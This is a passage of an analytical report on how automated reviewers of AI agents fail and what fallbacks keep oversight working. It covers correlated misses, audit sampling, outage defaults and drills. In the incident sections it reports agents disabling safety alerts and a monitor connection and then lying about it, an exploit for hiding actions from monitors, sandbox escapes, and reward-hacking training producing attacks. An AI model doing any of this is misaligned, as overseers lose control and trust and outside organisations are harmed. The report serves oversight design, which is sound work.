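Agents may also interfere with their monitoring. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that some did so during two internal coding tasks at OpenAI.

### When two checks miss the same item

An organisation can have an auditor check what the reviewer passed. How much this helps depends on whether the auditor misses the same items. Let *m*₁ be the reviewer's miss rate, *m*₂ the auditor's, and *r* the correlation of their misses. When *r* is 0, a miss by one tells nothing about the other. When it is 1, they miss exactly the same items. Then

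share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The product *m*₁*m*₂ is the share both would miss by chance. The rest comes from weaknesses they have in common. The formula rearranges the standard definition of correlation, with each miss counted as 1 and each catch as 0.

The table applies it to a reviewer and an auditor that each miss 10% of harmful actions. The last column assumes ten harmful actions a day.

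| Correlation *r* | Missed by both | Share of the reviewer's misses that the auditor catches | Missed by both in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 37 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% | 119 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 201 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 365 |

The NATS backup, which ran the same software as the main system, is an example of the bottom row.

At a correlation of 0.5, the auditor catches 90% of all harmful actions but only 45% of those the reviewer missed, which are the only ones that matter at that stage. If the auditor instead missed half of all harmful actions, but did so independently of the reviewer, the two together would miss 5% of harmful actions rather than 5.5%. It can therefore make sense to choose an auditor with a lower catch rate if its mistakes differ from the reviewer's.

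This trade has a limit. People who caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, would leave 8.6% undetected even if their misses were unrelated to the reviewer's. In Anthropic's experiment, the correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's works out at only 0.09, but the testers missed so much that it could not have exceeded 0.14. A low correlation is therefore reassuring only when both miss rates are low.

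Shared misses are also hard to estimate from what the checks catch. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches and the number of fish that appear in both, and an organisation could try the same with its two checks. Suppose there are 100 harmful actions and each check catches 90. If their misses are unrelated, both checks will catch the same 81 actions on average, and the estimate is 90 × 90 / 81 = 100, which is correct. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the average overlap rises to 85.5 and the estimate falls to 94.7. The two checks have then found 94.5 actions between them, so the estimate implies that they missed only about 0.2, when they actually missed 5.5.

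### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. A fairer measure removes this chance agreement:

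similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. This number equals *r* for a reviewer and an auditor that can only pass or block items and that miss equally many harmful ones. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to questions with more than two possible answers. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and factors in the probability each model assigns to each answer.

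They applied it to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, most of them multiple-choice. To keep the comparison fair, they sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

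Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small model got only 41% right and Llama 51% when the same questions were multiple choice. A judge that shares a model's misconception has no basis for rejecting the resulting answer, and a reviewer could miss a flaw in an agent's plan for the same reason.

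Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, which covered 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

The 60% can't be used as *r* in the formula, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while *r* depends on how often both are wrong. If reviewers can only pass or block, the only wrong verdict on a harmful item is to pass it, so two reviewers that both miss it always agree. The result shows that models share misconceptions, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions two of them would both let through.

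In a more relevant part of the study, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs fitted a job, and compared these with the researchers' own ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between the errors was about 0.65. This probably overstates how many mistakes the models share, because the researchers calculated both models' errors from the same human rating, and any oddity in that rating counts as a shared error.

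Using an auditor from another company seems to help only a little. After adjusting for accuracy and some other traits, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs did, by 2 percentage points on one of the two leaderboards and 7 on the other. A different company name also doesn't guarantee a different model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

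Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested reviewers of agents' actions. Newer models are more accurate, so if the trend has continued, their mistakes are more alike. But the models in these studies all answered the same questions, while real reviewers can work from different evidence. For example, Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, while OpenAI's internal monitor reads the agent's reasoning. Two such reviewers may well miss fewer of the same things, even if they run on similar models.

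### A second look at what the reviewer passed

OpenAI has begun to look for silent misses by sampling. Under the system it described in October, small classifiers first screen a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while working) for signs of trouble. OpenAI sends a random 5% of what the classifiers clear to an AI reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Its most advanced training runs and its internal use of Codex go straight to the AI reviewer.

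Such a sample reveals a gap sooner if the gap lets more harmful actions through. If the screen misses three harmful actions a day, the sample will include one about once a week. An AI reviewer that recognises 90% of the sampled misses will find the first after seven days on average. One that recognises only 45%, as in the example with a correlation of 0.5, will take about 15 days.

Rare failures take much longer to find. If the screen misses one harmful action a month, even an AI reviewer that recognises 90% of the harmful actions it checks will take nearly two years on average to find the first. The sample also tests only the initial screen. To find the AI reviewer's misses, someone would have to sample what it passes and have a person or a different kind of reviewer judge those cases.

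### Who noticed first in 2026?

The table gives dates for seven incidents in 2026. It lists when the company found out separately from when it told the people affected, because those people can't protect themselves until they know. A dash means the sources cited here don't include that information.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | When it told those affected | When it became public | Who noticed first | Was a monitor running? |
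|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: internal agent exposes user and company data | March | After two hours | – | By July | – | – |
| Anthropic: models breach three organisations during tests | From April | – | – | 30 July | – | – |
| Google: agent oversteps in a test | May | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | September | OpenAI | – |
| OpenAI: New South Wales government site | June | 29 September | After a 48-hour review | 2 October | OpenAI | – |
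| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face | Security monitoring yes, monitoring of reasoning no |
| OpenAI: model in training reaches the internet | September | Within 15 minutes | – | By October | OpenAI's monitor | Yes |

The delays had different causes. In the New South Wales case, agents accessed unpublished historical data on bushfires. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which cites a Guardian report, OpenAI took three to four months to notice and then reviewed the case for two days before telling the state. Nearly all of that delay came from the failure to notice. In the Medicare case, OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the access. It had known about the access for at least the last ten of those days, and a faster monitor would not have shortened that part of the delay.

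Readers can't use the table to calculate how often monitors fail, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found, which would make monitors look worse, and attempts that a monitor stopped before they became news, which would make them look better. The dashes for Meta and Google mean that an outsider doesn't know whether a monitor was running there, and so can't tell whether a reviewer missed something or never saw it. Those two failures need different repairs.

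### Searching the logs afterwards

Once a company learns that its monitoring had a gap, it has to search its records for what else happened. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for unintended activity by its agents. That is over $15 million a month, and OpenAI expects the search to take months.

The search was already expensive in August, when OpenAI was mainly investigating the Hugging Face break-in. By then OpenAI had scanned more than 7 billion logs, using 3 million hours of processor time. Experts told Fortune (2026) that this processor time was worth between $4 million and $15 million. People could not have done the scan instead, because at one second per log, 7 billion logs would take one person more than 900 years of full-time work.

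Srikumar and Nguyen write that in cybersecurity, monitoring built after a breach always costs more than monitoring built in advance. OpenAI's costs fit that claim but don't prove it, because the reports cited here don't give the cost of monitoring the same work live. Live checks can be fairly cheap. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing cost of one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a costly one only on what looked risky. But those classifiers check what a model writes, and reviewing long series of actions may cost more.

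Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the search had led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations by 26 September, including four Australian government bodies. By 2 October, the number of Australian government sites had reached six. These are minimum figures, because the search was still going on and will also have missed some cases.

OpenAI uses its own models, including Codex, to read the logs. If these models share blind spots with the monitors that were running at the time, they may overlook the same incidents those monitors missed. An affected organisation would then have to find the intrusion in its own records, as Hugging Face did.

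## Which arrangements keep a fallback usable?

When an automated reviewer stops, the surrounding software has to deal with the next action within seconds, so its owner must decide in advance whether the software will let actions through, block them or hand them to a person. The best choice depends on how much harm a bad action or a delay would do, and on how many bad actions people catch.

### What each default costs

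Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *H* the cost of that harm, *D* the cost of delaying an action, *h* the share of harmful actions that people catch, and *c* the cost of one human review. The expected cost per action is then

fail-open: *pH*

fail-closed: *D*

handover: (1 − *h*)*pH* + *c*

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, each harmful action costs $50,000, blocking an action costs $20 in delay, and having a person review it costs $5. Letting everything through then costs an average of $50 per action, and blocking everything costs $20. If people catch 13.6% of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, handing every action to them costs an average of $48.20, because each $5 review prevents an average of $6.80 of harm. People would have to catch 70% of the harmful actions for handover to cost as little as blocking.

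The order changes when the harm is smaller.

| Cost of one harmful action | Fail-open | Fail-closed | Handover, 13.6% caught | Handover, 70% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1.00 | $20.00 | $5.86 | $5.30 |
| $10,000 | $10.00 | $20.00 | $13.64 | $8.00 |
| $20,000 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $22.28 | $11.00 |
| $50,000 | $50.00 | $20.00 | $48.20 | $20.00 |

At the lower catch rate, handover is not the cheapest default at any value of *H*. Handover costs less than fail-open only if *pH* is more than *c*/*h*, and less than fail-closed only if *pH* is less than (*D* − *c*)/(1 − *h*). Both can be true only if *h* is greater than *c*/*D*, which is 25% here. At the 39% average catch rate in *Looks Fine to Me*, handover is the cheapest default when the harm costs between about $12,800 and $24,600.

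The handover formula leaves out the time an action waits for a person and the harmless actions that people wrongly refuse. It also assumes there are enough people to judge every action, but the team of five in the earlier example could judge only 3.6% of them. The rest would still need one of the other two defaults.

An organisation can use different defaults for different actions. During an outage, it could block deletions of shared data but allow edits that version control can undo. It should also assume a higher *p* while the reviewer is down, because an attacker who can crash the reviewer will choose that moment to act. If one action in a hundred were harmful, letting actions through would cost an average of $100 per action, even if each harmful one did only $10,000 of damage.

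OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company combines handover and blocking for its own training runs and tests. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

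Under this rule, an unclear case ends in a pause. The rule might have made a difference in June, when on-call staff advised that the hacking tests did not need to stop. An hour would have been soon enough in OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face break-in, where the alert came more than 30 hours before the breach. But an hour is far too long when an agent is leaking a password.

The rule also depends on someone responding when paged. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for test environments that acts without waiting for a person. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts someone.

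### Signs that the reviewer is working

Many programs send a heartbeat, a regular signal that they are still running, but an automated reviewer can keep sending one without reviewing anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) treats whether a checker ran on the intended item and whether it can tell good items from bad ones as separate questions. A heartbeat can't fully confirm either, because it shows only that the program is running.

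A better signal is for every verdict to record which version of the item the reviewer judged and which version of the reviewer judged it. The system can then refuse any action that has no matching verdict. This would have exposed GitHub's skipped jobs, which count as successes although no check ran.

The list of actions has to come from a source other than the reviewer, or an action that bypasses the reviewer will be missing from both lists. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

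A rejection must also block the action. Jarmak points out that a review can record a rejection while the action remains possible, and recommends testing a gate by trying to make it fail. For an automated reviewer, that means submitting an action it should refuse and checking whether the action still runs.

### Planted test cases

Airport X-ray machines can insert the image of a weapon into the scan of a real passenger's bag, then display a notice that it was artificial. Supervisors can therefore measure each screener's catch rate without waiting for someone to bring a real weapon. The owner of an automated reviewer can do the same with planted commands, as long as the system intercepts them before they take effect.

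A few planted cases can reveal a silent failure. Suppose a reviewer's catch rate for one kind of harmful command falls from 90% to 60%. Out of 30 planted commands, a reviewer that still catches 90% would miss seven or more about 3% of the time, while one that catches 60% would do so about 98% of the time. Staff could run that test in an afternoon. In the earlier example, staff who watched only the number of alarms needed roughly two months to be fairly sure of a fall from 91% to 73%.

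Planted cases can't reveal a weakness that nobody has thought to test. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by having AI agents search for weaknesses. Their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave them limited internet access.

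The search also tested the monitors. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from the monitors. This is moderately reassuring, but it is the company's own account and does not rule out a more difficult route.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models' hacking skills to run a similar search first. The model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wants partners to repeat this at length because even an unlikely escape could happen in a real evaluation, which may run thousands of times. It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look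 for workarounds when a task is impossible.

### Auditing what the reviewer passed

An audit of passed items can find kinds of misses that nobody thought to plant. If a share *q* of the passed items is bad, a random sample of *n* has a (1 − *q*)ⁿ chance of containing none. This chance is about 5% when *q* is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If an auditor finds nothing bad in a random sample of 3,000 passed items, the true share of bad items is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

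In the workload used throughout, only 0.1% of actions are harmful before review, so finding no harmful actions in a sample of 3,000 passed ones barely rules out a reviewer that catches nothing. The two-stage classifier would leave about 1.7 harmful actions among 9,952 passed ones, or 0.017%. To show that the rate was below this level, an auditor would need to check about 17,600 passed actions and find none harmful, which would take the team of five 49 days.

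The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad item. If the auditor recognised only 39%, a clean sample of 3,000 would put the rate below about 0.26%, a limit higher than the rate with no reviewer.

Auditors can learn more from fewer items by sampling where harm is more common. The simple rule described earlier picked out 1,000 of the day's actions, including eight of the ten harmful ones. If the team checked about 375 items from that group and found no harm, it could rule out a reviewer that caught nothing. The check would take about a day. The other two harmful actions are outside the group, so the team would still need to sample some of the remaining actions at random.

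Before the incidents it reported in July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for evaluations in general it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Such a review can't stop a breach, and it can miss one that isn't in the sample.

An audit should also cover the warnings that people have dismissed. Anthropic found that when its automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, human reviewers sometimes mistakenly dismissed the warnings as false positives, which kept those tasks in use for longer.

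### Adding a second reviewer

The effect of a second reviewer depends on which actions it checks. The earlier calculation counted a harmful action as missed only if both reviewers missed it, so two reviewers that each catch 90%, with unrelated misses, catch 99% together. If the second reviewer checks only the actions the first one flagged, and an alarm stands only when both agree, they catch 81%. That arrangement reduces false alarms but misses more harmful actions.

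OpenAI's screening with small classifiers mostly works like this, because the AI reviewer checks only a random 5% of what the classifiers clear. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it monitors.

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning also benefits from being paired with a second monitor that reads only the model's actions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that written reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

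The two reviewers should also not depend on the same equipment or access. Jarmak describes an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and its recovery data, so it could damage one as easily as the other. The human fallback can have the same weakness. Many Cloudflare customers could not switch off a faulty rule because the login page depended on a tool that had also failed.

### Drills and successors

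In an outage drill, staff switch the reviewer off on purpose and see how well the fallback works. Jarmak tests recovery by writing down what should happen before stopping anything, then stopping the system at the exact point the design is meant to protect. Writing the expected result down first prevents staff from deciding afterwards that whatever happened was acceptable.

A drill can be run so that every action still gets checked. Suppose five people make the decisions for an hour while the automated reviewer keeps judging in the background. About 417 actions arrive, and the team judges 60. When the drill ends, staff can immediately apply the reviewer's stored verdicts to the other 357 and compare its verdicts on the 60 with their own. On average, fewer than one of the 417 actions would be harmful, so staff would learn almost nothing about how often the team catches harmful actions unless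 the drill included planted ones.

Some problems are easier to find in a drill than in a written plan. At NATS, a drill on a public holiday could have shown that the engineer who knew the system best needed about an hour and a half to arrive. It would probably not have found the duplicate waypoint code that stopped the software. None of the sources cited here measures whether drills improve human review of AI agents, so the argument for them relies on examples like this one. Drills also give people some unassisted practice, though the colonoscopy results raise doubts about whether that alone preserves skill.

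People may also need to repair or replace the reviewer. Wikipedia's *Core bots*, a volunteer-maintained list, covers bots whose loss would noticeably disrupt the encyclopedia and discusses who could take over each one. As of April 2025, ClueBot NG's code was public and the bot ran on shared servers, where a committee could arrange a handover. But the code relied on an uncommon neural network library, so a new operator might be able to run the bot but not maintain it.

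Other bots on the list were in a worse position. The operator of Yapperbot, which invites editors to discussions, had vanished in 2020, and a plan to adopt the bot had been moving slowly for months. The code for SineBot, which signs comments that users forget to sign, was not available, and it was unclear where the bot ran. The bot that manages requests to rename articles ran on someone's personal machine, but a second bot already had approval to replace it.

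Approval in advance matters because an outage is a bad time to decide who may run a powerful program. A company could keep a similar list for its AI monitors. The list should include knowledge as well as code, because when NATS's supplier rewrote the flight plan software, it left out a useful check that NATS had no record of.

### Cutting the number of items

If people can't judge everything that arrives, the remaining option is load shedding. In the backlog model, cutting incoming work by a fifth after the outage would double the five-person team's spare capacity from 60 to 120 judgements a day. The team could then clear the two-day backlog by hand in 161 days instead of 321. Stopping incoming work completely would reduce this to 54 days.

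Load shedding is less effective during the outage itself, when people have to review every item. The organisation would have to cut arrivals by 96.4% for the team to keep up. NATS had to impose restrictions on roughly this scale once its stored flight data ran out.

Wikipedia's volunteers have used rules to reduce the work that AI-written text creates. One article reviewer described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". In August 2025, the English-language edition allowed editors to nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, which avoids a discussion that can keep a bad article online for a week. This reduced the time volunteers spent on each article, though not the number of articles that arrived.

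In March 2026, the same edition banned contributors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit their own text or translate an article from another edition. A ban reduces the load only if contributors obey it or someone can recognise text that breaks it. Since 24 September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned users who paste text containing traces of a major chatbot. The warning appears before the edit reaches a volunteer, but not if someone removes the traces before pasting.

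The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, instead removed an incentive by ending its payments to people who found security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, made the change at the end of January 2026 because worthless AI-written reports were taking up too much of a small team's time. Some people who would have found real flaws may also stop looking, and its maintainers will never know which flaws they would have reported.

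In April 2026, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic reduced its review load by freezing all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Environments are the tasks used in reinforcement learning (RL), the part of Anthropic's training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards good results. Staff were creating environments faster than automated checks could vet them, and a person had to decide every flagged case.

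During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of these environments for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat, and put them back only after repairs. It also rebuilt its review process, though some flawed environments still get through.

To find out how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several that Anthropic had released, did not misbehave as much. The experiment concentrated the flaws far more than normal training would, but it suggests that missing them in this kind of review can have serious consequences.

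### What the summer's pauses covered

After the break-ins described earlier, both companies stopped parts of their work. The table gives the latest status that the companies or the cited reports describe. "Inference" means running a trained model. Astra is a model that OpenAI suspected of having critical hacking ability.

| Company | What it paused | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters, in runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Limited code execution returned fairly quickly; other work resumed case by case |
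| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for deployment | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | On hold on 18 August; restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Astra workloads that did not yet meet the new security standard | Many still paused on 18 August; later status not stated |
| OpenAI | In September, training, evaluation and tool-using inference of its most capable models | RL training and internal inference resumed on 1 October |
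| Anthropic | Outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Its own tests of those skills | Paused briefly; running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Most RL resumed by 31 August; some environments still paused then, later status not stated |

OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gives 28 August as the restart date. None of these pauses stopped all AI work at either company. While its largest run was on hold, for example, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards.

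The September pause followed the incident in which a model in training reached the internet through a wrong setting. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates that incident to 2 September, but OpenAI says training resumed 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause around 20 September. Training resumed without internet access, which OpenAI intends to withhold until it considers its safeguards adequate.

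How much a pause helps depends on what people repair during it. Anthropic used its pause to build the classifier that blocks escapes. OpenAI strengthened its research environments in August, but a model escaped again in September. OpenAI's monitor flagged that escape within 15 minutes, so the August work may have improved detection more than containment. Removing internet access leaves less for the monitor to catch for as long as the restriction lasts, while the benefit of a pause can disappear when the same work resumes unchanged.

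OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter controls brought great cost and delays to its research. Both are part of *D*, and a company in a close race may judge them higher than an outsider would. The company also doesn't bear all of *H*, since some of the harm falls on organisations such as Hugging Face. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to pause too little.

### What European law will require

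The European Union's AI Act addresses oversight in Article 14, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance
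- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force six days before that date, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education, employment and the administration of justice. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

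Article 14 does not mention the failure of an automated reviewer, and many reviewers will fall outside it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. They also cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% could not be conclusively classified. An ordinary coding agent and the classifier that checks its commands would probably not be covered.

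If an agent did fall under Article 14, for example because it ranked job applicants, a stopped reviewer inside that system would reasonably count as a dysfunction that people must be able to detect. But the article sets no minimum catch rate or number of staff, requires no drills, and doesn't specify whether actions should pass or wait when a check is missing. The stop button comes closest to a fail-closed mechanism, but someone has to notice the problem and press it. Article 15, on robustness, mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a possible measure but doesn't require them.

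The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it has no clear duty to implement all of the provider's measures. A provider could therefore recommend a fallback team that the deployer never sets up.

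They also doubt that the listed powers suit agents. An automatic shutdown needs a trigger that someone has specified in advance, but an agent may do something nobody anticipated. Returning to a safe state may be impossible after an irreversible action.

The rule on automation bias has a similar weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. A warning in a manual could make a reviewer aware of the bias without changing the long series of harmless requests that encourages automatic approval.

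Article 14 does require a second human check in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

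## How far does the evidence from other systems carry over to AI monitoring?

Wikipedia's volunteers made up for a missing automated reviewer in 2011, though they took longer than the bot. An AI company can expect a similar recovery only if its work resembles Wikipedia's in the ways that made that recovery possible. Most AI monitoring lacks some of Wikipedia's advantages, but an operator can usually make an agent wait without putting anyone in danger, an advantage that neither Wikipedia nor NATS had.

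### Conditions behind the earlier results

Wikipedia failed open and still recovered because editors could restore the earlier version of a page, any reader could see the damage, and many volunteers had permission to repair it. Grokipedia's readers could also see errors and were willing to help, but they had no power to correct articles. NATS had people with that power, but so few that it had to slow the flow of aircraft. Cloudflare couldn't slow its flow, because a web page needs its score while loading. The time people took to notice ranged from seconds at NATS to weeks at Grokipedia.

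Wikipedia probably met two more conditions. A fault in ClueBot NG did not create vandalism, so the reviewer and the people it reviewed failed independently. Vandals also presumably didn't know the bot was down, so they had no reason to change their behaviour. Neither condition is safe to assume for AI agents, which may run on the same model as their reviewer and may be able to tell whether anything is checking them.

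The table applies these conditions to three tasks. The entries are judgements drawn from the cases in this section and earlier ones, not measurements.

| Condition | Code review before merging | Approval of live actions | Monitoring inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can undo bad items | Mostly, until release | Often not | Partly |
| Outsiders can see them | In public projects | Mainly if the harm reaches them | Mainly if the harm reaches them |
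| Many people are able and willing to step in | Often | Usually one user | A small staff |
| Someone can slow the flow | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a cost to research |
| Someone notices the outage | Depends on the settings | Quickly, if verdicts stop | Sometimes not for months |
| Reviewer and agent fail independently | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Agents behave the same without the check | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but some have disabled monitors |

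### Code review is closest to Wikipedia

A team can revert a merged change much as an editor reverts vandalism, and a merge can usually wait a day. Zhu and Cai note that a narrow coding agent, with tests and a record of its changes, may be easier to verify than a stronger agent that operates an account through the screen. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people still review most pull requests, so they would already be reviewing code if the automated reviewers failed.

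Judging by Wikipedia's experience, corrections would slow down if the AI reviewers stopped there, but people would still get through most of the work. Wikipedia is a poorer guide to how well they would do it. Most private code has far fewer readers than a Wikipedia article, so a subtle fault is less likely to be noticed. Even the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, who could test the code, missed most of the hidden defects. Reverting a change also doesn't restore data that the faulty code has already deleted.

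Sometimes an outage stops both the writing and the review of code. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had service disruptions that lasted two to three hours, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Protos' *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* reports that Cursor's cloud agents and review agents were degraded at the same time. If both stop, few unreviewed changes pile up. An outage is more dangerous when it stops only the reviewers while agents continue on another provider.

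Unlike vandalism in an article, which leaves ClueBot NG running, a code change can also remove a check. In October, OpenAI found that an agent moving a program had removed the program's connection to a safety monitor to make the code match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user it had not, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). If someone merged such a change during an outage, the program would stay unmonitored after the code reviewer came back. A team clearing its backlog should therefore start with changes that affect monitors, tests or permissions.

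### Live actions are closer to air traffic control

When its classifier stops returning verdicts, Claude Code blocks the actions the classifier should have checked, much as NATS held back flights. As at NATS, people can take over only a small part of the work, so agents that need approval would almost stop.

Paused agents should recover faster than the airlines did after the NATS failure. Planes and crews were in the wrong places, but a paused agent can usually resume where it stopped, unless someone has changed its files in the meantime. Agents already spend much of their time waiting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions are idle for around 80% of the time until a person responds. Some work could also continue during an outage. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends software that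 tracks which planned steps depend on a blocked action and lets the agent carry on with the others.

NATS also found no safety incidents resulting from its system failure, but that result doesn't carry over to people who approve actions by hand. Its staff were entering flight plans, not looking for a rare dangerous one, and restrictions kept traffic at a level controllers could manage. Anthropic's paid testers were shown a dangerous command, and most approved it. NATS's experience therefore supports blocking actions during an outage more than asking users to approve them.

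Some monitors review actions without holding them back. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, the company's monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. Stopping the agent at that point doesn't undo the action. Coverage also depends on how a developer's software connects to the model. OpenAI can stop some conversations automatically, only sends alerts about others, and doesn't apply this monitor to requests made through the Chat Completions interface.

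Once an email has gone to a customer or a bank transfer has been made, it may be too late to correct an error. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) adds that agents work quickly and can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread before anyone reviews it. OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. That advice is more reasonable than the testers' results may suggest, because a person who sees three important requests a day can give each more attention than one who sees fifty in a session. None of the sources cited here measures how much this improves the catch rate.

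### Monitoring inside a laboratory is closer to Grokipedia

AI companies keep the records of their internal agents private, as xAI did with its review process, so outsiders can't notice that the checking has stopped. Grokipedia held suggestions back when its review failed, but when a monitor that reads logs afterwards stops, the agents keep working. Errors can then accumulate as they did on Wikipedia, but without volunteers to find them.

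People read very few transcripts (records of an agent's work) even when the monitoring system is working. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people review about 50 of these after other AI systems have filtered and summarised them. Anthropic says it flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people see at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

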